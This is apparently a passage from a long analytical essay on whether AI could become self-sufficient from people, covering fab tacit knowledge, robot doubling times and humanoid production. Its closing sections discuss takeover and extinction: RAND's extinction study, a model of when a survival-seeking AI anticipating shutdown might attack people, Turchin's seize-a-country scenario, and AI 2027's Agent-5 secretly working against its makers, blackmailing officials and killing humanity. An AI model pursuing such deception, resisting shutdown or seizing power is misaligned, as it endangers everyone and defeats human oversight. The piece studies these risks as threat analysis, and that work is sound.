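The world economy makes all its own mines, fabs and lorries, so it already has complete closure if people count as one of its parts. AI could therefore become self-sufficient by having machines replace people in the existing economy, without anyone inventing a compact factory like NASA's. This would require machines that can do the workers' jobs and have the workers' knowledge.

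### If every chip worker vanished

*Tacit knowledge* is practical know-how that workers have but haven't written down. Lee illustrates it with a thought experiment in which all the employees of the semiconductor industry disappear, leaving their machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs. Thousands of people in Taiwan know details such as which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault.

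There is good evidence that fabs rely on tacit knowledge. Semiconductor Engineering's *Advancing Autonomous Fabs* describes current maintenance as "labor-intensive" and "experience-based", and Asia Business Daily's Korean report adds that workers still record much of it by hand. TSMC evidently doesn't think documents are enough for training. Its 2025 annual report describes a training policy of 70% experience, 20% feedback and guidance, and 10% formal education, and the company also sends experts to suppliers' factories for hands-on training. The percentages are a guideline and don't measure how much knowledge is tacit.

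However, a lot of knowledge that outsiders lack is written down. Between 2013 and 2025, TSMC's staff registered 656,387 trade secrets in an internal system. If Lee's survivors found those records along with the textbooks, they would have a much better chance. An AI that TSMC had already given access to the records would have the same advantage, and could read them all.

Cotra's first reply to Lee is that companies will already have trained AI on this work, because automating it is profitable. Lee doubts that the profit is so large, since replacing a fab's staff would save their wages but might not make the fab much faster. Collier and Cotra answer that the main gain would be being able to build and staff more fabs when AI companies want more chips than TSMC can make.

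TSMC's new AI Design Kit supports Cotra's first reply. It supplies the company's process and design knowledge in a form that AI agents can use. TSMC expects it to make digital chip design three to five times as productive and some analogue design up to six times, although analogue work depends heavily on experienced engineers (Mynavi News' *半導体設計をAIエージェントが自律化、TSMCが「AI Design Kit」で目指す生産性向上* (2026)). But chip designers work on computers, which can record every change they make, whereas a technician who can feel that a seal is badly seated leaves no such record unless somebody installs cameras and sensors.

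Cotra's second reply is that AI may become very good at learning unfamiliar work. An AI could read the textbooks for a task nobody had taught it, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Nvidia's coding agents, which taught robots to install GPUs, already do a limited version of this.

Chip production would make such learning slow. If a wafer takes 100 days to finish, an AI that waited for each result before trying again would get fewer than four attempts a year. Engineers get faster feedback by measuring wafers between steps, and they test several settings at once by dividing a batch into groups. An AI could do the same and share each lesson with all its copies. It would still have to keep the machines working while it learned, and a serious mistake could break one it did not yet know how to repair.

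Lee's thought experiment is also harsher than what Cotra forecasts, because the experts vanish before anyone has prepared a replacement. Cotra assumes companies will spend years automating the software and the physical work together, while the experts are still there to correct mistakes. Tacit knowledge is therefore a strong argument against AI becoming self-sufficient soon after a sudden catastrophe, but a weaker one against AI getting there gradually with people's help.

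### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years of January 2026 and is more likely than not within ten. Lee puts the chance within 20 years at under 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

Lee expects it to take 10–20 years to get from a humanoid prototype with all the necessary abilities to the 100 million or a billion affordable, repairable robots that could replace people. He bases this forecast partly on his reporting on robots. Six years before the debate, he visited George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, which carried lunches along pavements at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since then, but the robots are still not everywhere, and Lee suspects that repairs, human labour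 and thin profits held them back.

Cotra expects the automation of physical work to follow the pattern of office work. Programmers first automated arithmetic and chess with specialised software, and then language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time. If robots become similarly general, they could take over many of the remaining jobs at around the same time too.

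Much of the disagreement is about whether the stages of the supply chain will be automated separately or together. Suppose each of Globaia's 109 stages had a 99% chance of running without people by 2036. If those chances were independent, the chance of all 109 doing so would be only 33%. If one general-purpose robot could do the remaining work at every stage, the overall chance could be close to 99%. The evidence from fabs in 2026 favours Lee for now, because companies are still adapting robots to particular machines. SEMI's survey supports him less, since its average date for automated maintenance falls within Cotra's ten years, though that date concerns only one part of one stage.

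Cotra also thinks AI might become self-sufficient without humanoid robots, because highly intelligent systems could direct people and laboratory robots to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that a sufficiently capable AI would probably find some way, but thinks it could take decades. He points out that engineers can build aeroplanes but are nowhere near building an artificial bird that is as energy-efficient as a real one and can land on a branch.

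An older estimate is even longer than Lee's. In a 2024 study, Yamakawa had chatbots rate the difficulty of 21 technologies that a self-sustaining AI would need, including self-repair, chip factory maintenance and self-replication. Yamakawa concluded that complete self-sufficiency could take more than a century, though human help could shorten that considerably. The chatbots relied on general knowledge, so their ratings are much weaker evidence than a survey of people who maintain chip factories.

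Lee treats the spread of humanoids as the main sign to watch because he expects specialised robots to do 95–99% of a job and leave the rest to a person. Cotra would count any machine that reduced the number of people the supply chain needs. By that measure, progress at TSMC has been modest. Its total staff grew by 8% in 2025, to 90,557, while the number of technicians grew by 2%, to 24,917. Automation may partly explain why the company added relatively few technicians, but it still needed more of them than the year before.

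## How fast machines could build more machines

TSMC still needs technicians because no machine can do their whole job. If AI systems could do that job and all other manual work as soon as they had robots, their only constraint would be a shortage of robots. How long that shortage lasted would depend on the *doubling time*, the time a stock of robots or machinery takes to produce another stock of the same size.

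Manufacturers are shipping roughly 50,000 humanoid robots a year. Timothy Lee's lower figure for the number that could replace human workers is 100 million, which is 11 doublings higher. Those doublings would take 66 years at six years each, 11 years at one year each, and five and a half years at six months each.

### Two rough estimates of a year

Davidson and Hadshar, researchers at Forethought, estimated the one-off gain from having AI direct human workers. In May 2025, they also asked how quickly the number of robots could double once robots had replaced those workers. They assumed today's machinery, run by cheap and plentiful AI.

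The first method in Forethought's note treats manufacturing as a single factory that makes more factories. If a plant's yearly output is worth as much as its buildings and machines, it could in principle double in a year. The doubling time is therefore the value of the capital divided by the value it adds each year. American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the note has "billion" instead of "trillion", evidently a slip), so the doubling time is about 2.1 years.

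Large factories often take more than a year to build, and the calculation leaves out wages, which are very roughly half the cost of producing capital. But a factory without people can run all night, and Davidson and Hadshar expect this to more than make up for the omitted wages. They then make the assumption that affects the result most and has the least evidence, which is that very capable AI would get two to four times as much output from the same equipment. This brings the doubling time to about a year or less.

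The ratio also leaves out compounding and wear. New machines can start producing before the two years are up, which would shorten the doubling time to about 17 months. If a tenth of the stock wore out each year, the doubling time would rise again to 22 months. More seriously, new factories need ore, electricity and roads, and the $5.4 trillion doesn't cover the mines and power stations. Much of manufacturers' output is food, medicine and other goods that can't be used to build factories.

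The second method starts with a humanoid robot that is as capable as a person and costs about $100,000. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. The robot would do three times as much work by running day and night, and double that if AI directed it to work as well as the most productive people. Its work would then be worth $240,000 a year, so it would pay for itself in five months.

That is too fast, because the price of a robot includes only a small charge for the factory that made it, whose cost the owner spreads over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots and factories had to double every year, that charge would be ten times as high. If they doubled every two years, it would be five times as high, which the value of the robots' work would cover, since each would do $480,000 of work in those two years. Building factories in weeks, if anyone could do it, would also cost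 far more than building them in a year or two. These corrections lengthen the estimate to one to two years. Davidson and Hadshar then allow for AI doing the human office work that may account for half the cost of a robot, which brings the estimate back to about a year.

They give this method less weight than the first, and their estimate of the first doubling time changes from about a year in the main text to "a few years" in the appendix.

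The $240,000 figure is easy to doubt because the humanoids that load wheel bearings at ZhaoFeng Mechanical take about two and a half times as long as a skilled worker, according to City News Service. A robot that slow, working three times a person's hours, would do $48,000 of work a year and need just over two years to repay $100,000, not counting repairs. The fastest fixed arms are quicker than the worker, with a cycle time of ten seconds according to the same article, so a factory built for machines might avoid much of this problem by not using humanoids.

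Davidson and Hadshar compare their estimates with the most recent doubling of the world's robots, which took six years. Growth has not picked up since. The stock of industrial robots rose by 9% in 2025, according to DCNews' *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja*, and at that rate it would double in eight years. Income Magazine's *Cinci milioane de roboți funcționează în prezent în fabricile din întreaga lume* (2026) reports that the International Federation of Robotics expects yearly installations to rise by about a third between 2025 and 2029. But these numbers reflect how many robots factories wanted while people did the rest of the work, and the world could have made more if demand had been higher.

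### Binder's self-copying economy

Damon Binder's August 2026 estimate includes the mines and power stations that the single-factory calculation leaves out. Binder uses the US government's *input-output tables*, which record what each industry buys from every other. The entry for aluminium smelting, for example, includes ore and electricity. Companion tables record the equipment and buildings each industry owns.

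The method is easiest to see with one industry. Suppose it uses up *a* dollars of its own goods for each dollar it produces, needs *k* dollars of capital per dollar of yearly output, and loses a fraction *d* of that capital to wear each year. If it reinvests everything left over, it grows at the rate

*g* = (1 − *a*) / *k* − *d*

With *a* = 0.5, *k* = 0.8 and *d* = 0.1, the growth rate *g* is 0.525 a year, so the doubling time, ln 2 / *g*, is about 16 months.

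In an economy with hundreds of industries, each industry has to grow fast enough to supply the others. John von Neumann showed how to find the mix of industries that can expand fastest together, with all outputs growing at the same rate. *Even if workers could live on air* (Vienneau, 2014) describes the special case in which wages are zero and robots make robots. The growth rate is still finite in that case, because machines take time to produce the materials for more machines.

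Binder applied this to the 2017 tables, which cover 402 industries, and found that a fully automated economy using American production methods could double its output about once a year. Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of its output and extra factories would have no workers.

Binder's more technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, adds the obstacles one at a time. Each row of the table below includes the obstacles from the rows above it.

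| What the calculation includes | Doubling time at today's hours | Doubling time running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Cost of robots and computing | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consuming part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

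In this model, making both robots and their computing ten times as expensive lengthens the doubling time only from 1.2 years to 2.1, at today's hours. In the fastest-growing mix, robot manufacturing is just 1.4% of output, while construction and machinery together make up about 37%, compared with 6% now. A shortage of robots would therefore result mostly from a shortage of buildings and machine tools.

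Energy is a bigger obstacle than metal. Binder calculates that building an economy four times as large with current methods would use up most of the remaining oil. Switching to solar or nuclear power would slow the growth but not stop it.

The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* drops the assumption that production methods stay the same. American industry's maximum growth rate has more than halved since 1947, because firms have replaced workers with costly equipment. A 1947 steel mill with fifty workers needs less capital per tonne than a 2017 mill with five. If robot labour were cheap, some of the old methods would become the better choice. Binder combines the savings from these methods with others, such as not building offices, and gets a doubling time of four to eight months without any new technology. These savings rest on rougher data than the original estimate, and Binder doubts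 that all of them are achievable.

### Several years of building first

Today's economy has the wrong mix of industries for such growth, because it is good at producing houses and services but makes comparatively few machine tools. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* therefore models the change to a suitable mix while holding people's consumption at its present level.

In this model, output of machinery and metals doubles within months. Electricity, which Binder treats as the best single measure of the economy's size, takes 4.3 years to double at today's operating hours, and the second doubling takes another 1.9. Running everything day and night cuts the first doubling to 2.4 years, but realistic construction delays lengthen it to about four. The number of robots grows from almost nothing to more than 20 million in around four years because existing industry builds the first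 ones, so they don't have to copy themselves from a tiny base.

A simpler calculation in the same part shows that the time total output takes to double depends only weakly on the initial investment. If investors put 13% of national income into a self-copying robot sector, output doubles in about five years. If they put in 0.1%, it takes about twelve. Cutting the investment by a factor of 130 makes the wait less than two and a half times as long, because the sector grows mostly by copying itself.

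The model assumes that a planner with perfect knowledge directs every industry, and its 402 industries describe an economy only coarsely. Readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked whether chip factories would be a bottleneck. Binder answered that chips need too small a share of the capital, and that an economy could allow for their long lead times by expanding production early. But he conceded that a bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger industry. ASML's lithography machines are a good candidate, because the tables record equipment in dollars, which hides the fact that lathes can't do the work of lithography machines.

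### Six weeks, and one task in twenty

Binder also calculates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks by replacing a worker who costs $30 an hour. That requires the robot to work all 8,760 hours of the year and do $262,800 of work, the equivalent of more than four full-time jobs. A robot that replaced one person working 2,000 hours a year would do $60,000 of work and pay for itself in six months. A robot that worked at the speed of ZhaoFeng's robots, for the 20 hours a day that Agility promises for Digit 5, would pay for itself in about four months.

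Any of these would still be an excellent investment, provided the robot lasted. But payback time measures how quickly a robot earns back its price, not how quickly robots can make more robots. If a robot earns $30,000 by packing parcels, its owner can spend that money on another robot only if somebody has already built the factory and made the gears and chips. Wages would also fall once millions of robots competed for the same work.

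The number of robots could also grow faster than the payback time suggests. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) calculate that a robot replacing a $50,000 job would repay its cost in under six months, and note that such returns would attract outside money. New robots would then not have to be funded from the earnings of existing ones, and the limit would be how quickly factories could build them. The payback time is therefore a poor measure of how soon people could have the robots, although a short one is good evidence that they would want them.

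Binder also claims that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. Suppose a product takes 20 hours of labour and machines take over 19 of them. The same workforce then has time to make 20 times as many products. In general, if a share *s* of the working hours still requires people, output can grow by a factor of 1/*s*, which is five when *s* is 20% and 100 when it is 1%.

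The calculation is correct as long as everyone can move to the remaining tasks. That assumption is reasonable if the tasks are simple and close together. It would fail for years if they included servicing lithography machines or were scattered over thousands of mines and pylons. At one doubling a year, 20-fold growth takes a little over four years, so engineers would have that long to automate the last tasks before growth slowed.

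The economists Jones and Tonetti include this kind of limit in a model of automation where every task is essential. Even infinite output of some tasks leaves total production finite, because the slow tasks limit it. Binder's arithmetic also gives a finite ceiling, though a high one, at a factor of 20. That ceiling depends on people doing the twentieth task, and without them production would be zero.

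### Humanoid production in 2026

Humanoid production is already doubling faster than Binder's economy would, though from a tiny base. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that companies made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output had been doubling every six months. According to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026), Counterpoint expects more than 50,000 shipments in 2026, which would mean doubling about every seven months. Other counts are much higher. World Journal's *全球人形機器人 中包辦97%產量* (2026) reports that one Chinese industry group claimed more than 40,000 from China alone in the first half of the year.

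Denain and Rivière consider the trend anomalous because most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Only about 7,000 humanoids sold in 2025 were for industrial and professional use, according to DCNews, and many of those were used to produce training data. Carmakers that test humanoids typically have fewer than ten.

The average price of a Unitree humanoid fell 72%, from about $82,600 in 2023 to roughly $23,000 in 2025, according to Hindustan Times. Some of that drop probably comes from selling more of the child-sized G1, which Binder lists at around $13,500. The G1 can't do a factory job, so its low price doesn't bring Binder's six-week payback any closer.

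Tesla has the most ambitious plans. It has started making its Optimus humanoid in Fremont, California, on a line designed for a million robots a year, according to Tesla Mag's *Optimus* (2026). It has not published how many it has made or what one will cost. ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026) reports that Elon Musk hopes to reach 20,000 a week by the end of 2027. His record on such targets is poor. In January 2025 he said Tesla would build 10,000 that year, and a year later he spoke of several hundred, according to IBTimes Australia's *Elon Musk Says Optimus Robots Will Ship to Customers in 2027* (2026). Optimus has about 10,000 unique parts and an entirely new production line, and Musk has warned that output will be "extremely slow at first".

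The supply of parts would not prevent a large increase in humanoid production. The scarcest parts are precision gearboxes called reducers, which let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world makes enough reducers for about 500,000 humanoids a year, if no other product used them. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* reaches a similar view by counting a humanoid as roughly four industrial arms. At the 2025 rate of about 600,000 arms a year, that would be 150,000 humanoids. The magazine doubts the demand forecasts, because they assume a capable, efficient and safe humanoid that nobody has built.

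Denain and Rivière also ask what would happen if such a robot appeared and demand jumped at the end of 2027, assuming people still run the factories. A new plant takes six to nine months to build at best in China and two years or more in most Western countries, so companies would spend much of 2028 building factories instead of robots. They think production of 1.5–3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5–10 million is plausible. Making ten million a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas and 40,000 to 120,000 people to operate them.

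If production reached ten million a year by then and kept doubling annually, the total would pass 100 million about three years later. The shortage of robot bodies would have lasted roughly six years from the jump in demand. That is shorter than the 10–20 years Timothy Lee allows between a capable prototype and a robot workforce, mainly because he expects durability and repair to take a long time to get right. Past emergencies suggest an increase on this scale is possible but not quick. American fighter plane output grew 2.8-fold a year during the Second World War, and the country took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

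### What could stretch the doubling time

Falling costs should shorten the doubling time, since robots that are half as hard to make can multiply twice as fast. The cost of solar power fell by 20% with each doubling of production. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd (2025) suggests the same rate as a reasonable guess for robots. Three doublings would then halve the cost. If the doubling time started at a year and halved after every three doublings, the 11 doublings to 100 million robots would take five and a half years instead of 11.

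The fall in costs depends on someone buying the robots. Three doublings from 2026 output would bring production to about 400,000 humanoids a year, probably more than theme parks and laboratories want. Unless humanoids become useful at ordinary work first, costs could stop falling long before they are cheap enough to replace people. Sales to laboratories and visitor centres still help a little, because they pay for better motors and gearboxes.

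Construction delays matter more the faster capital could otherwise grow. Suppose capital could grow at a rate *r* if new machines worked immediately, but it sits idle for an average of *T* years before coming into use. The actual growth rate *g* then satisfies *g* = *r*e^(−*gT*). Binder puts *T* at about half the construction time.

| Average delay | Doubling time if *r* = 0.8 a year | Doubling time if *r* = 2 a year |
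|---|---|---|
| None | 10 months | 4 months |
| 1 year | 17 months | 10 months |
| 2 years | 22 months | 14 months |

With a two-year delay, even an economy with far more productive machines would take over a year to double. For his faster estimates, Binder removes permit times entirely and assumes that robot crews match the fastest construction speeds demonstrated so far, such as the 168 days Tesla took to build its Shanghai factory. He argues that regulation could slow the boom in one place but not stop it everywhere, because some other state or country would want the profits. That is plausible for robot factories but less so for the whole supply chain, since a permissive country would still need ASML's machines and a lot of electricity.

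Wear could also slow the growth. A stock of robots that would double in a year without wear would take 3.6 years to double if the average robot lasted only two years, because so much of the output would go to replacements. The effect on Binder's whole economy would be smaller, since robots are a small part of it.

These models estimate how fast growth could be if machines did everything, not whether it will happen. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) considered nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and judged most unlikely to be decisive, but still found high confidence in explosive growth unwarranted. The person who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on a forum similarly complained that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is.

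### Flies, cells and very small machines

All these estimates assume factories full of large machines. A much smaller machine might copy itself much faster. An engineer who read *The AI Industrial Explosion* argued that most industrial processes run *N* times faster in equipment *N* times smaller, because everything moves a shorter distance. He noted that ovens and electric motors are exceptions. He estimated that a machine shop's doubling time would fall from about a year to five weeks if the shop were five times smaller, ran day and night, and used shorter-lived equipment. The small machines could later build full-sized ones.

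Living things show how fast self-replication can be. Some bacteria double within hours. Davidson and Hadshar prefer to compare machines with fruit flies, which have brains and can respond to their surroundings. At 29°C, a fly grows from egg to adult in seven days, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. Two flies could become 202 adults in eight days, doubling about every 29 hours. Rats, which are stronger and smarter than flies, can double in about six weeks.

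Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the number of robots might eventually double in days or weeks. They place this in the last stage, *nanotechnology*, when microscopic machines build a wide range of objects. The earlier stages are AI-directed labour and robot factories. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* calls the nanotechnology stage "atomically precise manufacturing".

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a sufficiently intelligent AI would not wait for people to build it a robot industry. In his view, it could instead design molecules that assemble into tiny self-copying machines. It would need people only for some early laboratory work, and they would not have to know what they were helping to make. If he is right, a shortage of robots would offer little protection, because the AI would need neither factories nor a mechanic's skill.

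Cells are good evidence that microscopic self-copying machines are physically possible, but weaker evidence that anyone could make such machines build whatever an AI wanted. A fruit fly can make more fruit flies but not a motor, and Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that no code exists for giving a fly instructions. Flies also depend on food made by other organisms. A population that kept doubling every 29 hours would grow from a milligram to a million tonnes in about two months, but this never happens because the flies run out of food. An artificial copier would also need a supply of materials and energy, and to replace industry, it would have to make things very different from itself.

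Engineers might still improve on biology. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that biological copying cannot sustain a large short-term loss to build infrastructure that would let faster copiers grow later. An AI could plan for such a loss. But no one has built a general-purpose self-copying machine, so any estimate of its doubling time is a guess about an unknown design, whereas Binder's figures describe existing factories.

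The other main reply to Yudkowsky is that chemistry has to be tested, because a computer can't always predict how a new molecule will behave among millions of others in warm water. If developing a machine required 50 two-week rounds of experiments, each depending on the one before, it would take almost two years however fast the AI could think. Running more experiments at once would help only where they didn't depend on one another.

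MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some experiments must happen in sequence and that others, such as drug trials in people, are hard to speed up. In one pessimistic model they consider, multiplying the number of researchers by ten million makes technology advance only about 13 times as fast. Even so, they expect the delays to be smaller than sceptics think. AI systems doing research could reuse old data, replace some experiments in biochemistry and materials science with simulations, and spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work choosing the most useful experiment to run next.

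How much time that would save depends on how accurately the particular molecules can be simulated. Proteins are the most favourable case, because AI can already predict the structures of many natural ones. It is much harder to design thousands of parts that work together, repair themselves and keep copying themselves outside a laboratory. Until it succeeded, an AI attempting this would also need working laboratories, with people or robots to run them.

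## What dependence on people means for AI takeover and extinction

An AI that needs people for work it can't do itself, such as running its laboratories, has a reason to keep them alive. How reassuring that is depends on the catastrophe being considered. After warnings from Anthropic researchers made headlines in September 2026, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* noted that some people use "doom" to mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of control over society.

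An *AI takeover* means AI systems gaining lasting control over humanity's future against people's wishes. It could leave most people alive and working, and it requires much less physical independence from people than extinction does.

| Outcome | What the AI needs | How long it has to run without people |
|---|---|---|
| A single disaster | People or existing machines to carry out the attack | Not at all |
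| Takeover, with people alive and working | Enough force, human or mechanical, to punish refusal | Not at all |
| Extinction that also ends the AI | A way to reach the last survivors | Until they are dead |
| Extinction that the AI outlives | A complete industry, from mines to chips | Indefinitely |

Only the last of these requires self-sufficient AI in Ajeya Cotra's sense. Noah Smith worries most about the first, in which a terrorist uses AI to design viruses.

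According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control, though that judgement predates the strongest models of late 2026. Axios says an AI would need to get much better at several things to do so, including long-term planning, hiding its actions, resisting shutdown and gaining access to real-world systems. Only the last of these has much to do with bodies.

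### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

Michael Vermeer, the lead author of RAND's paper on hijacked robots, also led RAND's May 2025 study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which he describes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered, and then tried to disprove it.

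They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to or how likely it was to try. A global collapse that left survivors did not count.

The team examined nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate heating of the climate. They found no plausible way for nuclear war to cause extinction. Even if an AI could launch all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads, some people would survive and might rebuild.

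Disease was harder to dismiss. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To cause extinction, an AI would therefore also have to find and kill people in communities that had isolated themselves. The researchers could not determine whether such a pathogen was a likely extinction risk, but they did not rule it out, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

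Speeding up ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. But gases far more potent than carbon dioxide could in principle make the whole planet uninhabitable. The researchers called this a true extinction threat and a "potential falsification" of their hypothesis, although they could not say how AI would play a key part in it. Vermeer concludes that killing everyone would be very hard for an AI but not impossible.

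The study concludes that an AI would need four capabilities, and that its attempt would fail if it lacked any of them:

1. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective.
2. It would have to gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants.
3. It would have to persuade people to help, and hide what it was doing for long enough.
4. It would have to keep operating without human maintainers.

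The fourth is necessary because the killing would not happen all at once. As people died, power stations and data centres would lose their staff, and the researchers expect that the infrastructure AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down". The AI would then stop running before it killed the last survivors.

This requirement is weaker than self-sufficiency, because the AI would only have to last until it had finished. A data centre with reliable power and no staff would probably lose little of its capacity in the first few months. An AI that had prepared a site with its own solar panels, spare parts and some working robots might keep running for years without being able to make chips. Whether that would be long enough depends on how well people could hide and whether the AI's machines could still search for them.

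The first requirement is also open to question. Vermeer says that none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident, which is plausible for the threats they chose. But Cotra mentions in Planned Obsolescence that a growing AI civilisation might have to adapt to heating or pollution from its own industry, and people would have to live with the same conditions. A large enough machine economy might make the planet uninhabitable for people even if no AI intended it. This could happen only late on, when the machines no longer depended on human workers.

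### Rotterdam and the railways

A month after the study appeared, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such dangers, replied with *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. It objects that people who seize power seldom do it by killing everyone. In 1940, German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. The group argues that once an AI had control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

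This is a strong objection to treating the difficulty of extinction as evidence of safety, but a weaker one to the study itself, which chose to examine extinction, as a reader pointed out under the reply. The group also complains that RAND considered only three threats when a superintelligent AI might think of others, which is true but would apply to any finite list.

The comparison with Rotterdam leaves out that the Dutch surrendered to an army already in their country, and that they had good reason to believe its aircraft could bomb another city. An AI without a body would have to use someone else's army, or control weapons that could do the same job. It might do so through soldiers who believed their orders came from people, or through a government that relied on its advice.

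Later in the same occupation, in September 1944, about 30,000 Dutch railway workers went on strike. The Germans brought in their own crews to run military trains and, for several weeks, blocked food shipments to the western cities. A famine that winter, which had several causes, killed around 20,000 people. The Germans' dependence on Dutch workers let the strikers make the occupation harder but not end it, because the Germans had replacement workers and could punish everyone else. An AI that ruled through human labour would face strikes too, and its position would improve with every job that a robot could take over.

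### Why a dependent AI might keep people alive

In Cotra's version of the protective argument, AI systems that killed everyone before they were self-sufficient would be "taking themselves down with us". An AI that wanted to survive would therefore avoid killing everyone until it had machines to replace them.

She offers this as a way to forecast danger, and she warns against waiting for self-sufficient AI before taking precautions. In the same post, she considers it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep firm control while people still did essential physical work.

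The argument depends first on the AI caring whether it continues to exist. There is good reason to expect this of an AI with long-term goals, since it can't pursue them after its servers stop. But this reason doesn't apply to a goal that a single event would satisfy. For example, an AI ordered to cause as many deaths as possible wouldn't need a power supply after carrying out the order.

An AI might also try to survive but misjudge what it needs, as Mona did when it ordered eggs for a café without a stove. A far more capable system would make fewer such mistakes, but judging whether it could survive without people is also far harder than stocking a café. Cotra expects a period in which robots do most of the work, people still do odd jobs throughout the supply chain, and nobody is sure how replaceable those people are. The AI might be unable to tell either, and it could not safely find out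 by removing everyone.

A cautious AI that was unsure whether it could keep running without people would delay an attack only if waiting looked safe. Suppose, for simplicity, that an AI cares only about its own survival and could certainly kill everyone. It would do better by attacking only if its chance of running without people were higher than its chance of surviving if it left them alone. If leaving them alone gave it a 99% chance of survival, it would have to be more than 99% sure that it no longer needed them. If it expected people to shut it down and put its chance of surviving if it left them alone at 10%, being 11% sure would be enough.

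An AI's dependence on people protects them least when it believes they are about to switch it off. This makes it risky to rely on a shutdown that takes weeks to organise and that the AI can see coming. An off switch that worked immediately would avoid this problem, because the AI would have no time to act.

Dependence also protects only the people an AI needs. Even 30 million workers, in line with Cotra's guess for today's AI, would be only about 0.4% of the world's population. Those workers would themselves need food, medicine and people to raise the next generation, so the AI would need more people than that. If each worker needed nine others, the total would be 300 million, or nearly 4%. In Cotra's scenario with a thousand people and millions of robots, the AI could do without almost everyone. It might still keep everyone alive for reasons other than needing their labor, such as goodwill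 or because killing them was risky.

Finally, an AI could wait. Cotra thinks AIs could become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into providing the infrastructure, perhaps in secret. They might not need to if companies were already building the robots for their own reasons. In two written scenarios that explore these possibilities, the AI gains power before it stops needing people.

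### Turchin's three steps

The futurist Alexey Turchin wanted a scenario that sceptics could not dismiss as magic. In *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, he supposes that nanotechnology doesn't work and that there is a fairly low ceiling on how intelligent an AI can be. He also sets aside the question of why an AI would want to kill anyone. The scenario then has three steps:

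1. The AI takes power in one country by manipulating people and cooperating with them.
2. It builds a large robotic industry there.
3. It attacks the rest of the world.

In the first step, the AI rules through human puppets. It might secretly advise a dictator or help a politician win an election. It needs no robots for this but depends entirely on people, and that dependence ends only when the second step is complete. Turchin expects the AI to use humanoid robots to operate machines designed for people, rather than as soldiers. Robots would build more robots, with chip factories as the main difficulty.

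He suggests that this might take around a year, which looks far too short. The robotic industry would have to grow to roughly the size of the world economy. Even if the captured country produced a quarter of the world's output and all its industry were already automated, that would take two doublings, or about two years at one doubling a year. But its industry would not already be automated, and in Damon Binder's model even the first doubling takes about four years. The country would also need lithography machines from ASML, unless it already had enough.

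A longer second step would make secrecy much harder. Turchin says the country would be most vulnerable to outside attack during this step. The AI might build underground to hide, but then it could not use sunlight for power. The delay would also give other AIs time to capture other countries, so the first AI might face rivals instead of controlling the world. These weaknesses are also why Turchin prefers nanotechnology as a route to extinction. Tiny machines could in theory multiply quickly without anyone noticing, whereas a conventional robot industry would be visible.

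Turchin distinguishes an AI's ability to do harm from its independence from people. He writes that an AI without robots could kill everyone and itself, or rule the world by enslaving people. It would need an independent robotic industry only to rule a world without people.

### The robots of AI 2027

In the second scenario, which comes from AI 2027, nobody has to hide the robots. AI 2027 is a detailed story about the near future that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors published in April 2025. In one of its two endings, nobody slows down, and a fictional American company called OpenBrain develops an AI, Agent-5, that secretly works against its makers.

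| Date in the story | What people can still do |
|---|---|
| December 2027 | They could probably still "pull the plug" if Agent-5 openly tried to seize power |
| 2028 | Workers build factories while Agent-5 instructs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses |
| End of 2028 | The new factories make a million robots a month |
| Late 2029 | People are obsolete, apart from a few niche industries that still supply the robot economy |
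| Mid-2030 | The AI kills them |

AI 2027 calls December 2027 probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their own future. The takeover in its scenario is therefore practically complete before the robot factories exist. Agent-5 takes over by giving good advice, lobbying and exchanging favours, and perhaps by blackmailing an official when it is sure it won't get caught. AI 2027 says the story would work even if the AI were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist.

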